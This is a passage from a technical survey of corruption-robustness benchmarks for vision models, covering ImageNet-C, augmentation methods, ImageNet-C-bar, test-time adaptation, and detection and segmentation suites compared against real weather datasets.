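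Using the saved files can change which model is more accurate. With fog at severity 1 applied in memory, a model trained on noisy pictures had 65.1% accuracy and the ordinary model had 67.3%. On the saved files, the model trained on noisy pictures had 62.9% and the ordinary model had 61.3%. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) therefore treats the saved and unsaved versions as separate tests.

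Using the saved files still ensures that everyone tests on identical images, and the notes for the original code (reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software) strongly recommend them for this reason. The notes also mention that another team's ordinary ResNet-50 had an mCE of 80.6% instead of 76.7%. A difference of almost four points between two baselines of the same design is large enough to hide a new method's effect or be mistaken for such an effect.

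Because every corruption has equal weight, the score also depends on how the designers divided up the list. Three of the fifteen corruptions are pixel noise, and a method that helps with one is likely to help with the others. Halving ResNet-50's error on these three alone would lower its mCE by about eight points. The models in *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* train on similar noise, so the paper also reports a score that leaves out the noise corruptions.

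Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition of corruption robustness weights each corruption by how often it occurs in the world. Nobody knew those frequencies, and they vary by use: fog is common in images from a camera on a mountain road, and JPEG compression is common in old web images. ResNet-50's error ranges from about 32% on brightness to 77% on impulse noise, so its average error in a particular use could be almost anywhere in that range.

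## Attempts to raise ImageNet-C scores and whether the gains were general, 2018 to 2022

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers reduced ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C from 76.7% to 53.6%, mostly by changing the images they trained it on. But some of the altered images resembled the test corruptions, and part of the gain disappeared on other kinds of corruption.

### Stylised images and texture bias

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether networks recognise an object by its shape or by its surface texture, such as fur or skin. They made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, for example a cat with the skin of an elephant, and asked people and networks to sort them into 16 categories. When an answer matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the shape 95.9% of the time for people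 and 22.1% of the time for ResNet-50. The networks' preference for texture is known as texture bias.

To reduce the bias towards texture, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which replaced the local texture but mostly kept the outlines. Networks restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet but only 10.0% on the stylised version, so small patches of texture were no longer enough to classify most pictures. A ResNet-50 trained on the stylised pictures chose the shape 81% of the time.

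Training on ordinary and stylised pictures together lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7% to 69.3% and improved its results on 13 of the 15 corruptions. Training on stylised pictures alone gave 77.3%, slightly worse than no stylising. This may not count against the idea that attention to shape makes a network robust, because mCE also includes the mistakes a network makes on clean pictures, and this network's clean accuracy was only 60.2%. Its published corruption errors work out to an average error of about 61%, so corruption added about 21 points to its error, compared with about 37 for the ordinary ResNet-50.

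The stylised network lost much less accuracy under corruption, although its shape bias may not be the reason. Painted pictures also train a network to tolerate changes in fine detail, whether or not it relies on shape. The results on blur favour this explanation. A network that relies on outlines should cope well with blur, but training on stylised pictures alone raised the corruption error on defocus blur from 75% to 89%. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that this happened because paintings contain too many sharp edges. *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026) continues the work on shape bias by looking for it in a network's pooling layers, which summarise small areas of the picture.

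### AugMix and DeepAugment

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, blended several mild alterations of a picture instead of applying one strong one. For each training picture x, their program

1. draws three random chains of one to three operations, such as rotating, shifting or posterising (reducing the number of colour levels),
2. applies each chain separately to the original picture,
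3. averages the three results pixel by pixel, with random weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that add up to 1, and
4. blends this average with the original, using another random weight m.

The result is

x_mix = m·x + (1 − m)·Σ wᵢ·chainᵢ(x)

If m is 0.6, the original photograph of a whippet still supplies 60% of every pixel value, so the dog remains recognisable. A single long chain of operations could distort it beyond recognition.

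AugMix also has a consistency loss, an extra quantity that training tries to reduce. The program makes two different mixtures of each picture, and the network assigns probabilities to the labels for the original and for both mixtures. Call these three sets of probabilities p₀, p₁ and p₂, and their average M. The consistency loss is their Jensen-Shannon divergence,

JS = (1/3) · [ KL(p₀‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M) ]

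where KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Training minimises the ordinary classification loss on the original plus λ·JS, where λ sets the weight of the second term. If the network gives "whippet" a probability of 90% for the original and 40% for a mixture, the loss rises even if "whippet" is the top label both times.

AugMix reduced mCE from 80.6% to 68.4% and clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%. The 80.6% baseline is the weaker of the two published figures for an ordinary ResNet-50. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) lists an ordinary ResNet-50 at 76.7% and AugMix at 65.3%. The gain is similar in both comparisons, at 12.2 and 11.4 points.

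Hendrycks and colleagues measured what each part contributes on CIFAR-10-C, which uses small images. The ordinary network's error was 26.9%. A single random chain reduced it to 17.0%, mixing several chains to 13.1%, and adding the consistency loss to 11.2%. Most of the benefit therefore came from the variety of the alterations. To follow the rule against training on the test corruptions, they removed five operations that might overlap with them (contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout, which hides part of the image) and added no noise or blur.

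DeepAugment followed in 2020. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie describe it in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) as altering a deep network's representation of a picture instead of the pixels. In Schneider and colleagues' comparison, DeepAugment has an mCE of 60.4% alone and 53.6% with AugMix.

### Training on noise

Earlier attempts to make networks robust by adding noise to their training images had given mixed results. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, found that success depended heavily on the strength of the noise. They fine-tuned a trained ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise on half the images in each batch, leaving the other half clean to preserve accuracy on clean images. With a well-chosen standard deviation for the noise, this method beat almost all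 earlier ones on ImageNet-C. They point out that the laboratory experiments of 2018, in which noise training did not help with other distortions, had used far stronger noise.

They then replaced the Gaussian noise with noise from a second, small network, the generator, which learns to confuse the classifier as much as possible. The training problem is

min_θ max_φ E[ L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ], with ‖δ‖₂ = ε

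Here θ is the classifier's parameters, φ is the generator's parameters, δ is the noise, L is the classification loss, and ε fixes the total strength of the noise. Training alternates between improving the noise and improving the classifier against it. The generator handles each pixel separately, so it can change how the noise is distributed but cannot produce spatial patterns. A second version allows the noise in neighbouring pixels to be related, which helped with the snow corruption, which looks similar to this noise.

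Schneider and colleagues report that this adversarial noise training gave an mCE of 63.4%, or 60.7% when combined with stylised pictures. But Gaussian noise is one of the fifteen test corruptions, and Rusak and colleagues chose its strength from nine values modelled on those in ImageNet-C. In response to the concern about overfitting, they report that their method does equally well when they leave the noise corruptions out of the score. This is a good answer for the average score, but the method could still do worse on individual corruptions.

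### Why noise training can hurt on fog

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) explains these losses in terms of frequency. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies describe gradual changes across the picture, such as from bright sky to dark ground, and high frequencies describe fine detail, such as fur. Photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies. Gaussian noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so it affects fine detail more than gradual changes, while fog and reduced contrast mainly affect the low frequencies.

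To put a number on this, the researchers took the change that a corruption C makes to a picture X and calculated how much of its energy is in the high frequencies:

‖H(C(X) − X)‖² / ‖C(X) − X‖²

where H is a filter that keeps only the highest frequencies. They argue that noise teaches a network to disregard fine detail and depend more on the coarse structure of the picture. This helps against corruptions of fine detail and does harm when the corruption affects the coarse structure.

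Their results on CIFAR-10-C fit this account. AutoAugment, in the last column, is an earlier method that trains on a mixture of many alterations tuned for accuracy on clean pictures. The mCE in this table is relative to the ordinary network, not to AlexNet.

| Accuracy on | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
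| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 83.1% | 68.8% | 85.6% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| All corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 86.1% |
| mCE | 100% | 98% | 108% | 64% |

Noise training raised average accuracy by more than five points but hardly changed mCE, which averages error ratios across corruptions. The ordinary network makes few mistakes on fog, and the noise-trained network makes almost three times as many, so the high ratio for fog offsets gains on other corruptions. On ImageNet, noise training raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 44.9% to 69.6% but lowered it under fog from 57.2% to 47.4%.

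In a more direct test, Yin and colleagues added noise that contained only certain frequencies. The ordinary network had less than half the error of the noise-trained one when the noise was at the lowest frequencies, but the noise-trained network did far better when it was at high frequencies.

Frequency is not the whole explanation, because training on low-frequency noise did not protect against fog. When the researchers trained a network on random noise matched to fog's strength at each frequency, its accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can ignore fine detail but not coarse structure, which carries most of the information in a photograph. The frequency account therefore works well for high-frequency corruptions but poorly for low-frequency ones. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision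 Models*, also find that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on its dataset, training method and design.

### Adversarial training

Researchers disagree about whether adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples, also helps against ordinary corruptions. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, it had much the same effect as training with Gaussian noise, improving accuracy on noise but reducing it on fog and contrast. Average accuracy on corrupted images rose by almost four points, but accuracy on clean images fell by nine points and mCE was worse than with ordinary training.

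Rusak and colleagues describe conflicting findings on whether adversarial training helps with common corruptions. One team had found that it helps with elastic distortion and JPEG compression on 100 ImageNet classes. When Rusak and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network on all 1,000 classes, it did slightly worse on those two corruptions and much worse on others. Their noise-trained network withstood adversarial attacks slightly better than an ordinary one. In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) conclude that the two kinds of robustness are independent.

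The frequency results suggest why the findings differ. A benchmark with many kinds of noise will favour adversarial training more than one with many kinds of weather. The comparison also depends on whether the researcher counts the accuracy lost on clean pictures. None of these experiments supports using a network's accuracy under adversarial attack in place of a test on corruptions.

### Similar augmentations and ImageNet-C-bar

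AutoAugment's results led Yin and colleagues to recommend more varied training pictures. But the more kinds of alteration a researcher uses in training, the more likely one is to resemble a test corruption. Mintun and colleagues showed this with motion blur. They trained networks on overlaid copies of the same picture, each slightly shifted, rotated or otherwise moved. Although none of these alterations is motion blur, overlaid shifted copies look blurred. These networks did much better on motion blur than one trained on clean pictures, whereas networks trained on colour changes did not.

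To measure resemblance, the researchers used the last hidden layer of a network that had received only ordinary training. This layer turns a picture x into a list of numbers, g(x). An alteration t is then represented by the average change it causes,

f(t) = E[ g(t(x)) − g(x) ]

Their minimal sample distance takes a large sample A of the alterations used in training and finds the one closest to the average effect of the corruption c:

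d = min_{a∈A} ‖ f(a) − E[f(c)] ‖

They use the closest alteration instead of the average because a few similar training pictures are enough to keep a network's error low. When they trained a network on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, its error on impulse noise stayed low until the mixture contained almost no impulse noise.

Mintun and colleagues then took nine simple alterations and trained a network on each of their 512 combinations. The distance predicted the error well for 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, with a rank correlation above 0.6. The correlation was 0.90 for impulse noise, which resembles solarising (an alteration that inverts bright pixels), but only 0.27 for brightness and 0.33 for JPEG compression.

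If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. To test this, the researchers built ImageNet-C-bar:

1. They created 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise patterns available online, at strengths that left the pictures recognisable to people.
2. They assembled 100,000 possible sets of ten, keeping only sets on which an ordinary network had nearly the same error as on ImageNet-C.
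3. They measured how far each set lay from ImageNet-C and chose the ten corruptions that contributed most to the distance.

The ten corruptions include a checkerboard that hides parts of the picture, concentric waves, sparkles, and the distortion seen through rippling water. The researchers fixed the procedure before looking at how any training method performed. The table gives errors for ResNet-50 as plain averages, not mCE, with all corruptions applied in memory. The last column gives the share of each method's improvement over ordinary training that remains on the new set.

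| Training method | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-C-bar error | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 65% |
| Stylised images | 52.4% | 55.8% | 33% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 13% |
| Adversarial noise | 48.8% | 53.9% | 41% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 58% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 55% |

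Every method lost part of its advantage on the new set, and Patch Gaussian, which adds Gaussian noise to square patches of the picture, lost nearly all of it. It was level with AugMix on ImageNet-C but four points worse on the new set. The ordinary network does equally well on both sets, so the new corruptions are not simply harder. Mintun and colleagues also tested five networks that owed their robustness to more training data or a different design. Three did better on the new set than on ImageNet-C, one did about the same, and one was a point worse.

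Even the gains that remained depended on the choice of corruptions. All the methods did well on one new noise that resembles impulse noise, although the distance measure had not rated the two as similar. Without that noise and the checkerboard corruption, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian had errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, compared with 57.4% for ordinary training. AugMix was still about three points better, so its gain seems to be partly general.

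The loss for stylised images is harder to explain, because painted pictures do not resemble the corruptions in either set. Mintun and colleagues suggest that stylising helps mainly with high-frequency corruptions, and ImageNet-C-bar has fewer of these.

The experiment shows that the ImageNet-C score does not measure robustness to unknown corruptions, which Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted it to measure. A practitioner might still reasonably care more about that score than about performance on concentric waves, which are rarer in photographs than fog or motion blur.

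### What follows for a fixed list of distortions

Mintun and colleagues liken the alterations used in training to a training set and ImageNet-C's fifteen corruptions to a very small test set. Researchers would normally develop a method on one group of corruptions and test it once on a different group. The four extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied for development are unsuitable for that purpose because they resemble the fifteen in the test.

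Leaving the exact test corruptions out of training is also not enough to show that a gain is general. Yin and colleagues trained networks on all the CIFAR-10-C corruptions except one and tested them on the missing one. Compared with an ordinary network, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 90.2% on impulse noise and from 56.8% to 85.0% on glass blur. Training on the other corruptions had evidently helped with the missing one.

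Laugros and colleagues criticise ImageNet-C's list of corruptions for including several kinds of noise and blur but no rotations, shifts or hidden objects. In their experiments with five broad classes, networks trained on one kind of noise kept at least 96% of their clean accuracy on the other kinds, and networks trained on one kind of blur did nearly as well on other blurs. They therefore count all the kinds of noise as one corruption and all the kinds of blur as another.

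A second list such as ImageNet-C-bar helps only until researchers begin to develop their methods on it. Any fixed public suite has the same weakness, so a score is more convincing if the method's developers did not have the suite when they made their choices. Robustness benchmarks will also have to change over time because, as Yin and colleagues argue, new training methods can create new weaknesses. Even AutoAugment made the network less robust at some frequencies.

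The problem extends beyond vision. In *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*, Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024) describe systems that improve on a specified measure at the expense of the broader goal or of other measures. They examined 74 papers that measure an additional property, such as robustness or fairness. In 62 of them, researchers tried to improve the measure, but only 48 papers examined how this affected other measures. The methods tested on ImageNet-C-bar are a milder case, since all of them still did better than ordinary training on that benchmark.

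### Adapting to the test images

In the standard ImageNet-C test, a network labels each picture as if it had never seen the corruption before. Schneider and colleagues argue that this understates robustness in many uses. A dirty lens affects every picture a camera takes, and a car's camera records many frames in the same sandstorm. The network could use the earlier pictures, even unlabelled, to adjust to the later ones.

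Their method uses batch normalisation, a step in most convolutional networks of the time. Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each feature at many points in the network so that its values have a mean of zero and a variance of one. At test time, a network normally uses the mean and variance recorded from its training pictures. Fog changes the features' mean and variance, so normalising with the recorded values gives later layers numbers in a range they were not trained on.

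Schneider and colleagues estimate the statistics again from n corrupted pictures and combine them with the recorded ones. For the mean, the formula is

μ = N/(N + n) · μ_train + n/(N + n) · μ_test

and the variance has the same form. N sets how much the old statistics count. If N is 16 and the network has seen 8 foggy pictures, the new mean is two-thirds old and one-third new. The method needs no labels and no further training.

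| mCE of ResNet-50 with | No adaptation | 8 images | Full adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.7% | 65.0% | 62.2% |
| Stylised images | 69.3% | 61.5% | 59.5% |
| AugMix | 65.3% | 55.4% | 51.0% |
| Adversarial noise | 63.4% | 56.1% | 53.6% |
| DeepAugment | 60.4% | 52.3% | 49.4% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6% | 48.4% | 45.4% |

For an ordinary ResNet-50, recomputing the batch normalisation statistics on corrupted images alone reduced mCE by 14.5 points, more than AugMix or adversarial noise training did without adaptation. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) independently reported a similar improvement at the same time. Much of the network's failure on corrupted images therefore came from badly scaled activations, while the features it had learned were still useful.

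TENT, which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues published in 2021, adapts a network by minimising the entropy of its predictions on the test pictures. If the network gives label k the probability p_k, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_k · log p_k

Entropy is high when the network spreads its probabilities over many labels and low when it is confident. Two labels at 50% each have an entropy of 1 bit, while 90% and 10% give about 0.47 bits. Minimising entropy needs no labelled images, but it rewards confidence whether or not the answer is right, so a network that starts with a wrong label may become more certain of it.

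The objection to all these results is that adaptation changes what the benchmark tests. The network must now see pictures with the same corruption before its statistics are reliable, and in Schneider and colleagues' test every batch contains a single corruption at a single severity. Someone who uploads one blurred photograph to a website supplies no such batch. Schneider and colleagues partly answer this by showing that, with a single picture, mixing in the statistics from training lowers ResNet-50's mCE to 71.4%. Most of the benefit still requires more pictures, and without the training statistics, adaptation needs about eight pictures to do better than no adaptation.

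A batch from ImageNet-C also contains a mixture of many classes. A camera over a cattle shed might record only cows for hours, and the new statistics would then reflect the cows as well as the dirt on the lens. Schneider and colleagues propose reporting scores both with and without adaptation. This seems right, because the score without adaptation measures performance on the first image after conditions change, while the score with adaptation measures performance on later images.

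Adaptation also helped less with networks trained on far more data. It lowered the mCE of a ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet from 66.6% to 56.7%. It barely changed the mCE of the same design trained first on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, from 51.7% to 51.6%, and raised that of a larger version from 45.7% to 47.3%.

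## Corruption suites for other tasks and their match with real conditions, from 2019

Self-driving cars need more than one label for the whole picture. Object detection labels each object and locates it with a rectangle, while semantic segmentation labels every pixel, for example as road, car or sky. From 2019, researchers extended ImageNet-C's fifteen corruptions to both tasks. Some driving datasets contain photographs taken in real snow, fog and darkness, so researchers could also check whether simulated corruptions predict how models perform in those conditions.

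### Object detection on corrupted pictures

In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) applied the fifteen corruptions at five severities to three detection datasets to create PASCAL-C, COCO-C and Cityscapes-C. PASCAL VOC and COCO contain everyday photographs, and Cityscapes contains street scenes from Germany and neighbouring countries.

The score for a detector is again average precision, but the detector ranks rectangles instead of whole images. A rectangle counts as correct if it overlaps enough with the one an annotator drew. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two rectangles share divided by the area they cover together. PASCAL requires an IoU of at least 50%, while COCO and Cityscapes average the score over thresholds from 50% to 95%, so their scores are much lower.

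If P_{c,s} is a detector's score on corruption c at severity s, its mean performance under corruption is

mPC = (1/15) Σ_c (1/5) Σₛ P_{c,s}

and its relative performance under corruption is

rPC = mPC / P_clean

Neither formula divides by AlexNet's results, and higher is better for both. rPC is the share of a detector's clean score that it keeps on corrupted images. The table gives results for Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, with a ResNet-50 backbone (the part of the network that turns the picture into features).

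| Test set | Clean score | mPC | rPC | mPC with stylised training pictures added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-C | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60.4% | 56.2 |
| COCO-C | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2% | 20.4 |
| Cityscapes-C | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33.4% | 17.2 |

The detector lost two-thirds of its score on Cityscapes, which has many small objects. Adding painted copies of the training pictures, as Geirhos and colleagues had done for classifiers, helped on all three datasets and lowered scores on clean pictures by at most 1.7 points.

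A stronger backbone also reduced the relative loss, though it barely changed the absolute one. On COCO, corruption lowered Faster R-CNN's score by 18.1 points with a ResNet-50 backbone and by 17.9 with the largest ResNeXt. Because the ResNeXt version had a higher clean score, it kept 56.6% of that score, compared with 50.2% for ResNet-50. Improving only the head, the part that turns features into labelled rectangles, didn't reduce the relative loss. Cascade R-CNN, which uses a more elaborate head with the same ResNet-50, raised the clean score to 40.4 but kept only 49.7% of it. Michaelis and colleagues conclude that once corruption has damaged the features, a better head can't recover the lost information.

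### Fog and blur that depend on distance

ImageNet-C's filters treat a picture as a flat surface. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, built a suite of twenty corruptions, most of which use the geometry of the scene. Many of them need only the picture and a depth map. Their fog follows the standard optical model

I(x) = R(x)·t(x) + A·(1 − t(x)), with t(x) = exp(−β·d(x))

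where R(x) is the clean picture at pixel x, A is the light scattered by the fog, d(x) is the distance from the camera, and β sets the thickness of the fog. The quantity t(x) is the fraction of the object's light that reaches the camera. If β is 0.02 per metre, 82% of the light from a car 10 metres away gets through, but only 14% of the light from one 100 metres away.

To imitate a lens focused at a particular distance, the program

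1. cuts the scene into layers by depth,
2. chooses one layer to keep sharp,
3. blurs each of the others according to its distance from that layer, and
4. puts the layers back together.

To simulate motion blur, the program turns the picture into a cloud of points in space, moves a virtual camera through them, and combines the views, so near objects smear more than distant ones. A few corruptions need a full three-dimensional model of the scene. For example, the program can move the camera until a plant hides part of a fridge, instead of covering the fridge with a grey square.

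Few datasets come with depth maps, so for ImageNet Kar and colleagues used another network's estimates of depth. On scenes with known depth, a model's errors on pictures corrupted with estimated depth and with true depth had a correlation of 0.79. (Correlations here are on a scale where 1 means that the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 means no linear relationship.)

They also tested realism by comparing their focus blur with versions made in Adobe After Effects, a commercial visual effects program. One model's errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.80, clearly higher than when ImageNet-C's defocus blur was compared with the After Effects versions. This supports the layered method, but the test compared two computer simulations and covered only one kind of corruption.

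Training methods rank mostly the same on ImageNet-3DCC, the version for classifiers, as on ImageNet-C. The exceptions again suggest that some gains on ImageNet-C are specific to its corruptions. Adversarial noise training beats AugMix on ImageNet-C but only matches it on ImageNet-3DCC, and combining DeepAugment with AugMix helps less on ImageNet-3DCC.

### Does robustness carry over from classification?

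*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) tests far more models, 76 for segmentation and 61 for detection, in 6,139 evaluations that also include adversarial attacks. It tests the segmentation models on the fifteen original corruptions and the detectors on 25, including some of the three-dimensional ones, with every corruption at severity 3. The usual score for segmentation is mean IoU, which compares the pixels the model assigns to each class with those annotators assigned to it, then averages over the classes. The main summary of robustness is a model's worst score on any corruption.

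For both tasks, models with transformer backbones were more robust to corruption than most of those with convolutional ones, as earlier work had found for classifiers. But ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional backbone, did about as well as the transformers in detection. The number of parameters mattered less than research on classification had suggested. Detectors that were more accurate on clean pictures were usually more accurate on corrupted ones too, but they still lost a lot of accuracy.

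These are similarities between broad trends. A direct test would measure a set of backbones as classifiers on ImageNet-C, then measure the detectors and segmentation models built on them. The results of Michaelis and colleagues come closest. ResNeXt-101 beats ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, and ResNeXt backbones also do better on COCO-C, but this compares only two families of network. Robustness may not carry over even between datasets for the same task. When researchers trained the same segmentation designs on Cityscapes and on ADE20K, a dataset of varied scenes, clean scores on the two datasets were closely related, but worst-case scores under corruption were only weakly related.

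The detectors' average scores on 2D and 3D corruptions were correlated, so *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* recommends using the 2D ones to rank detectors because they require less computation. But the detectors failed almost completely on 3D fog and motion blur. A researcher who used only the 2D corruptions might rank the detectors correctly and still badly overestimate how well they handle these conditions.

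### Real rain, snow and darkness

Michaelis and colleagues also tested detectors on BDD100K, a collection of driving videos labelled by weather and time of day. They trained on clear daytime images and tested on those taken in rain, in snow or at night. They also tested on Foggy Cityscapes, which adds simulated fog, designed to look realistic, to Cityscapes images.

| Test pictures | Conditions | Ordinary training | Stylised pictures only | Both |
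|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes-C | simulated | 12.2 | 14.7 | 17.2 |
| Foggy Cityscapes, thickest fog | simulated | 18.7 | 22.5 | 26.2 |
| BDD100K, rain | real | 27.6 | 21.0 | 28.0 |
| BDD100K, snow | real | 23.6 | 18.7 | 24.2 |
| BDD100K, night | real | 21.5 | 16.8 | 22.5 |

Training on both kinds of picture gave the best score in every row, and Michaelis and colleagues conclude that results on their benchmark predict results in natural conditions. The sizes of the gains don't match, though. Adding stylised pictures raised the score by 5.0 points on Cityscapes-C and 7.5 in the thickest simulated fog, but by 1.0 or less in real conditions. Training on stylised pictures alone beat ordinary training on both simulated driving tests and was several points worse on all three real ones. (On COCO-C, it was worse than ordinary training too, so the simulated tests also disagree with one another.)

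Part of the difference may come from BDD100K itself. Ordinary training scored 27.8 in clear weather and 27.6 in rain, probably because, as Michaelis and colleagues point out, many pictures labelled "rainy" show only wet roads. Rain lowered the score so little that no training method could have gained much. Night is a better test, since it lowered the score from 30.0 to 21.5.

### Real conditions in ACDC

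For *ACDC* (2021), Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool deliberately recorded more severe conditions. They drove around Switzerland and kept only footage with intense fog, rain, snow or darkness, never two of these at once. They then drove each route again in clear daytime weather and used GPS to match every picture to one of the same place. The dataset has 4,006 labelled pictures in bad conditions, about 1,000 per condition. It uses the same 19 classes as Cityscapes, so researchers can test Cityscapes models on it directly, and one such model had a mean IoU of only 38.0%.

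*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compares the mean IoU of segmentation models trained on Cityscapes when tested on ACDC and on Cityscapes pictures corrupted at severity 3.

| Simulated corruption | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all fifteen | ACDC as a whole | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
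| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first row that simulated corruptions are a reliable substitute for real ones when comparing models, though not for every type of corruption. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* repeats the comparison and counts even the weak correlations as support for simulating conditions instead of photographing them. This seems too optimistic. A correlation of 0.759 means the simulated average accounts for about 58% of the variation in the models' real scores (0.759² ≈ 0.58). For fog, the correlation is 0.349, which accounts for only 12%. The paper lists 26 combinations of design and backbone for Cityscapes, and with so few models the fog correlation could easily be due to chance.

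The high average may also have little to do with how realistic the corruptions are. A better segmentation model tends to score higher on clean, corrupted and foggy pictures, and this alone would produce a positive correlation. Agnihotri and colleagues correlated raw scores without correcting for clean accuracy, so their figures don't measure how much the corruption scores improve on predictions from clean accuracy alone.

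In the individual rows, a corruption's name is a poor guide to what it predicts. Simulated frost predicts results in real fog much better than simulated fog does, perhaps because both frost and real fog hide parts of the scene behind something pale. Simulated snow gives the best match, although it doesn't look like real snow to a person. ImageNet-C's brightness corruption makes pictures lighter, so it was unlikely to predict results at night well. Agnihotri and colleagues planned to add the three-dimensional corruptions, which would help show whether simulated fog predicts poorly because the filter ignores distance.

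Cityscapes and ACDC differ in country and camera as well as weather. Sakaridis and colleagues also filmed ACDC through the windscreen in fog, rain and snow, but mounted the camera outside the car at night and in clear weather. Some of the disagreement between simulated and real scores may therefore come from the country, the camera or its position rather than from fog or snow.

### Photographing ImageNet again

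In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) displayed 2,000 pictures from 200 ImageNet classes on a large screen in a dark room and photographed them again, with the ceiling lamps on or off. They varied the camera's ISO (the sensor's sensitivity to light, which adds noise when high), shutter speed, and aperture (the size of the lens opening). Their dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs. For the test half, they used 27 combinations of settings as well as the camera's automatic exposure.

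| Model | Original pictures | Automatic exposure | All 27 combinations | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| SwinV2-B | 92.0% | 60.1% | 65.6% | 89.0% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0 differ in accuracy by less than two points on the original pictures and by 19 points under automatic exposure. The two web-scale models at the bottom of the table lost the least. The right camera settings recovered nearly all the lost accuracy. However, the researchers found the best combination by looking at test results, so a camera whose settings had to be chosen in advance would do worse. Some of the photographs that the models handled best were so pale that people had trouble making out the object.

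Baek and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 in six ways and tested each version on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-ES, though they don't give a correlation between models' scores on the two. Adding AugMix and DeepAugment to basic alterations of the training pictures raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.7% to 57.4% but lowered it on ImageNet-ES from 50.4% to 49.1%. The six methods' rankings on the two tests are almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of about 0.03. This figure isn't a fair measure of ImageNet-C, however, because three of the methods trained on photographs from the same studio as ImageNet-ES, which gave them an advantage on that test.

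Another result in the same study seems to contradict this one. A different ResNet-50, trained with AugMix and DeepAugment, scored 61.4% over all camera settings, 11 points more than the ordinary network. According to Baek and colleagues, it was also trained on a much larger version of ImageNet, so the extra data may explain the gain. The fine-tuning experiment better isolates the effect of the altered pictures.

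Training on studio photographs raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES by four to six points. It changed results on ImageNet-C by at most one point in either direction, so learning to handle real changes of exposure did little to help with simulated corruptions.

The studio is also artificial. A picture on a screen emits light, has no depth and doesn't move, so a slow shutter can't smear it and a wide aperture can't blur its background. ImageNet-ES therefore mostly tests brightness and noise. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) introduced a successor, ImageNet-ES Diverse, with 192,000 photographs of objects that don't emit light. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) describes these objects as printed pictures under six kinds of lighting, so they avoid the screen's glow but still lack depth.

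### Severity and cause

Simulated corruptions remain useful for measuring how performance changes as conditions worsen in the same scene. On the same Foggy Cityscapes scenes, the ordinary detector's score fell from 36.4 without fog to 30.2, 25.1 and 18.7 as β rose to 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 per metre. ACDC can't be used for this comparison, because its makers kept only the worst weather and no two foggy pictures show the same scene with different amounts of fog.

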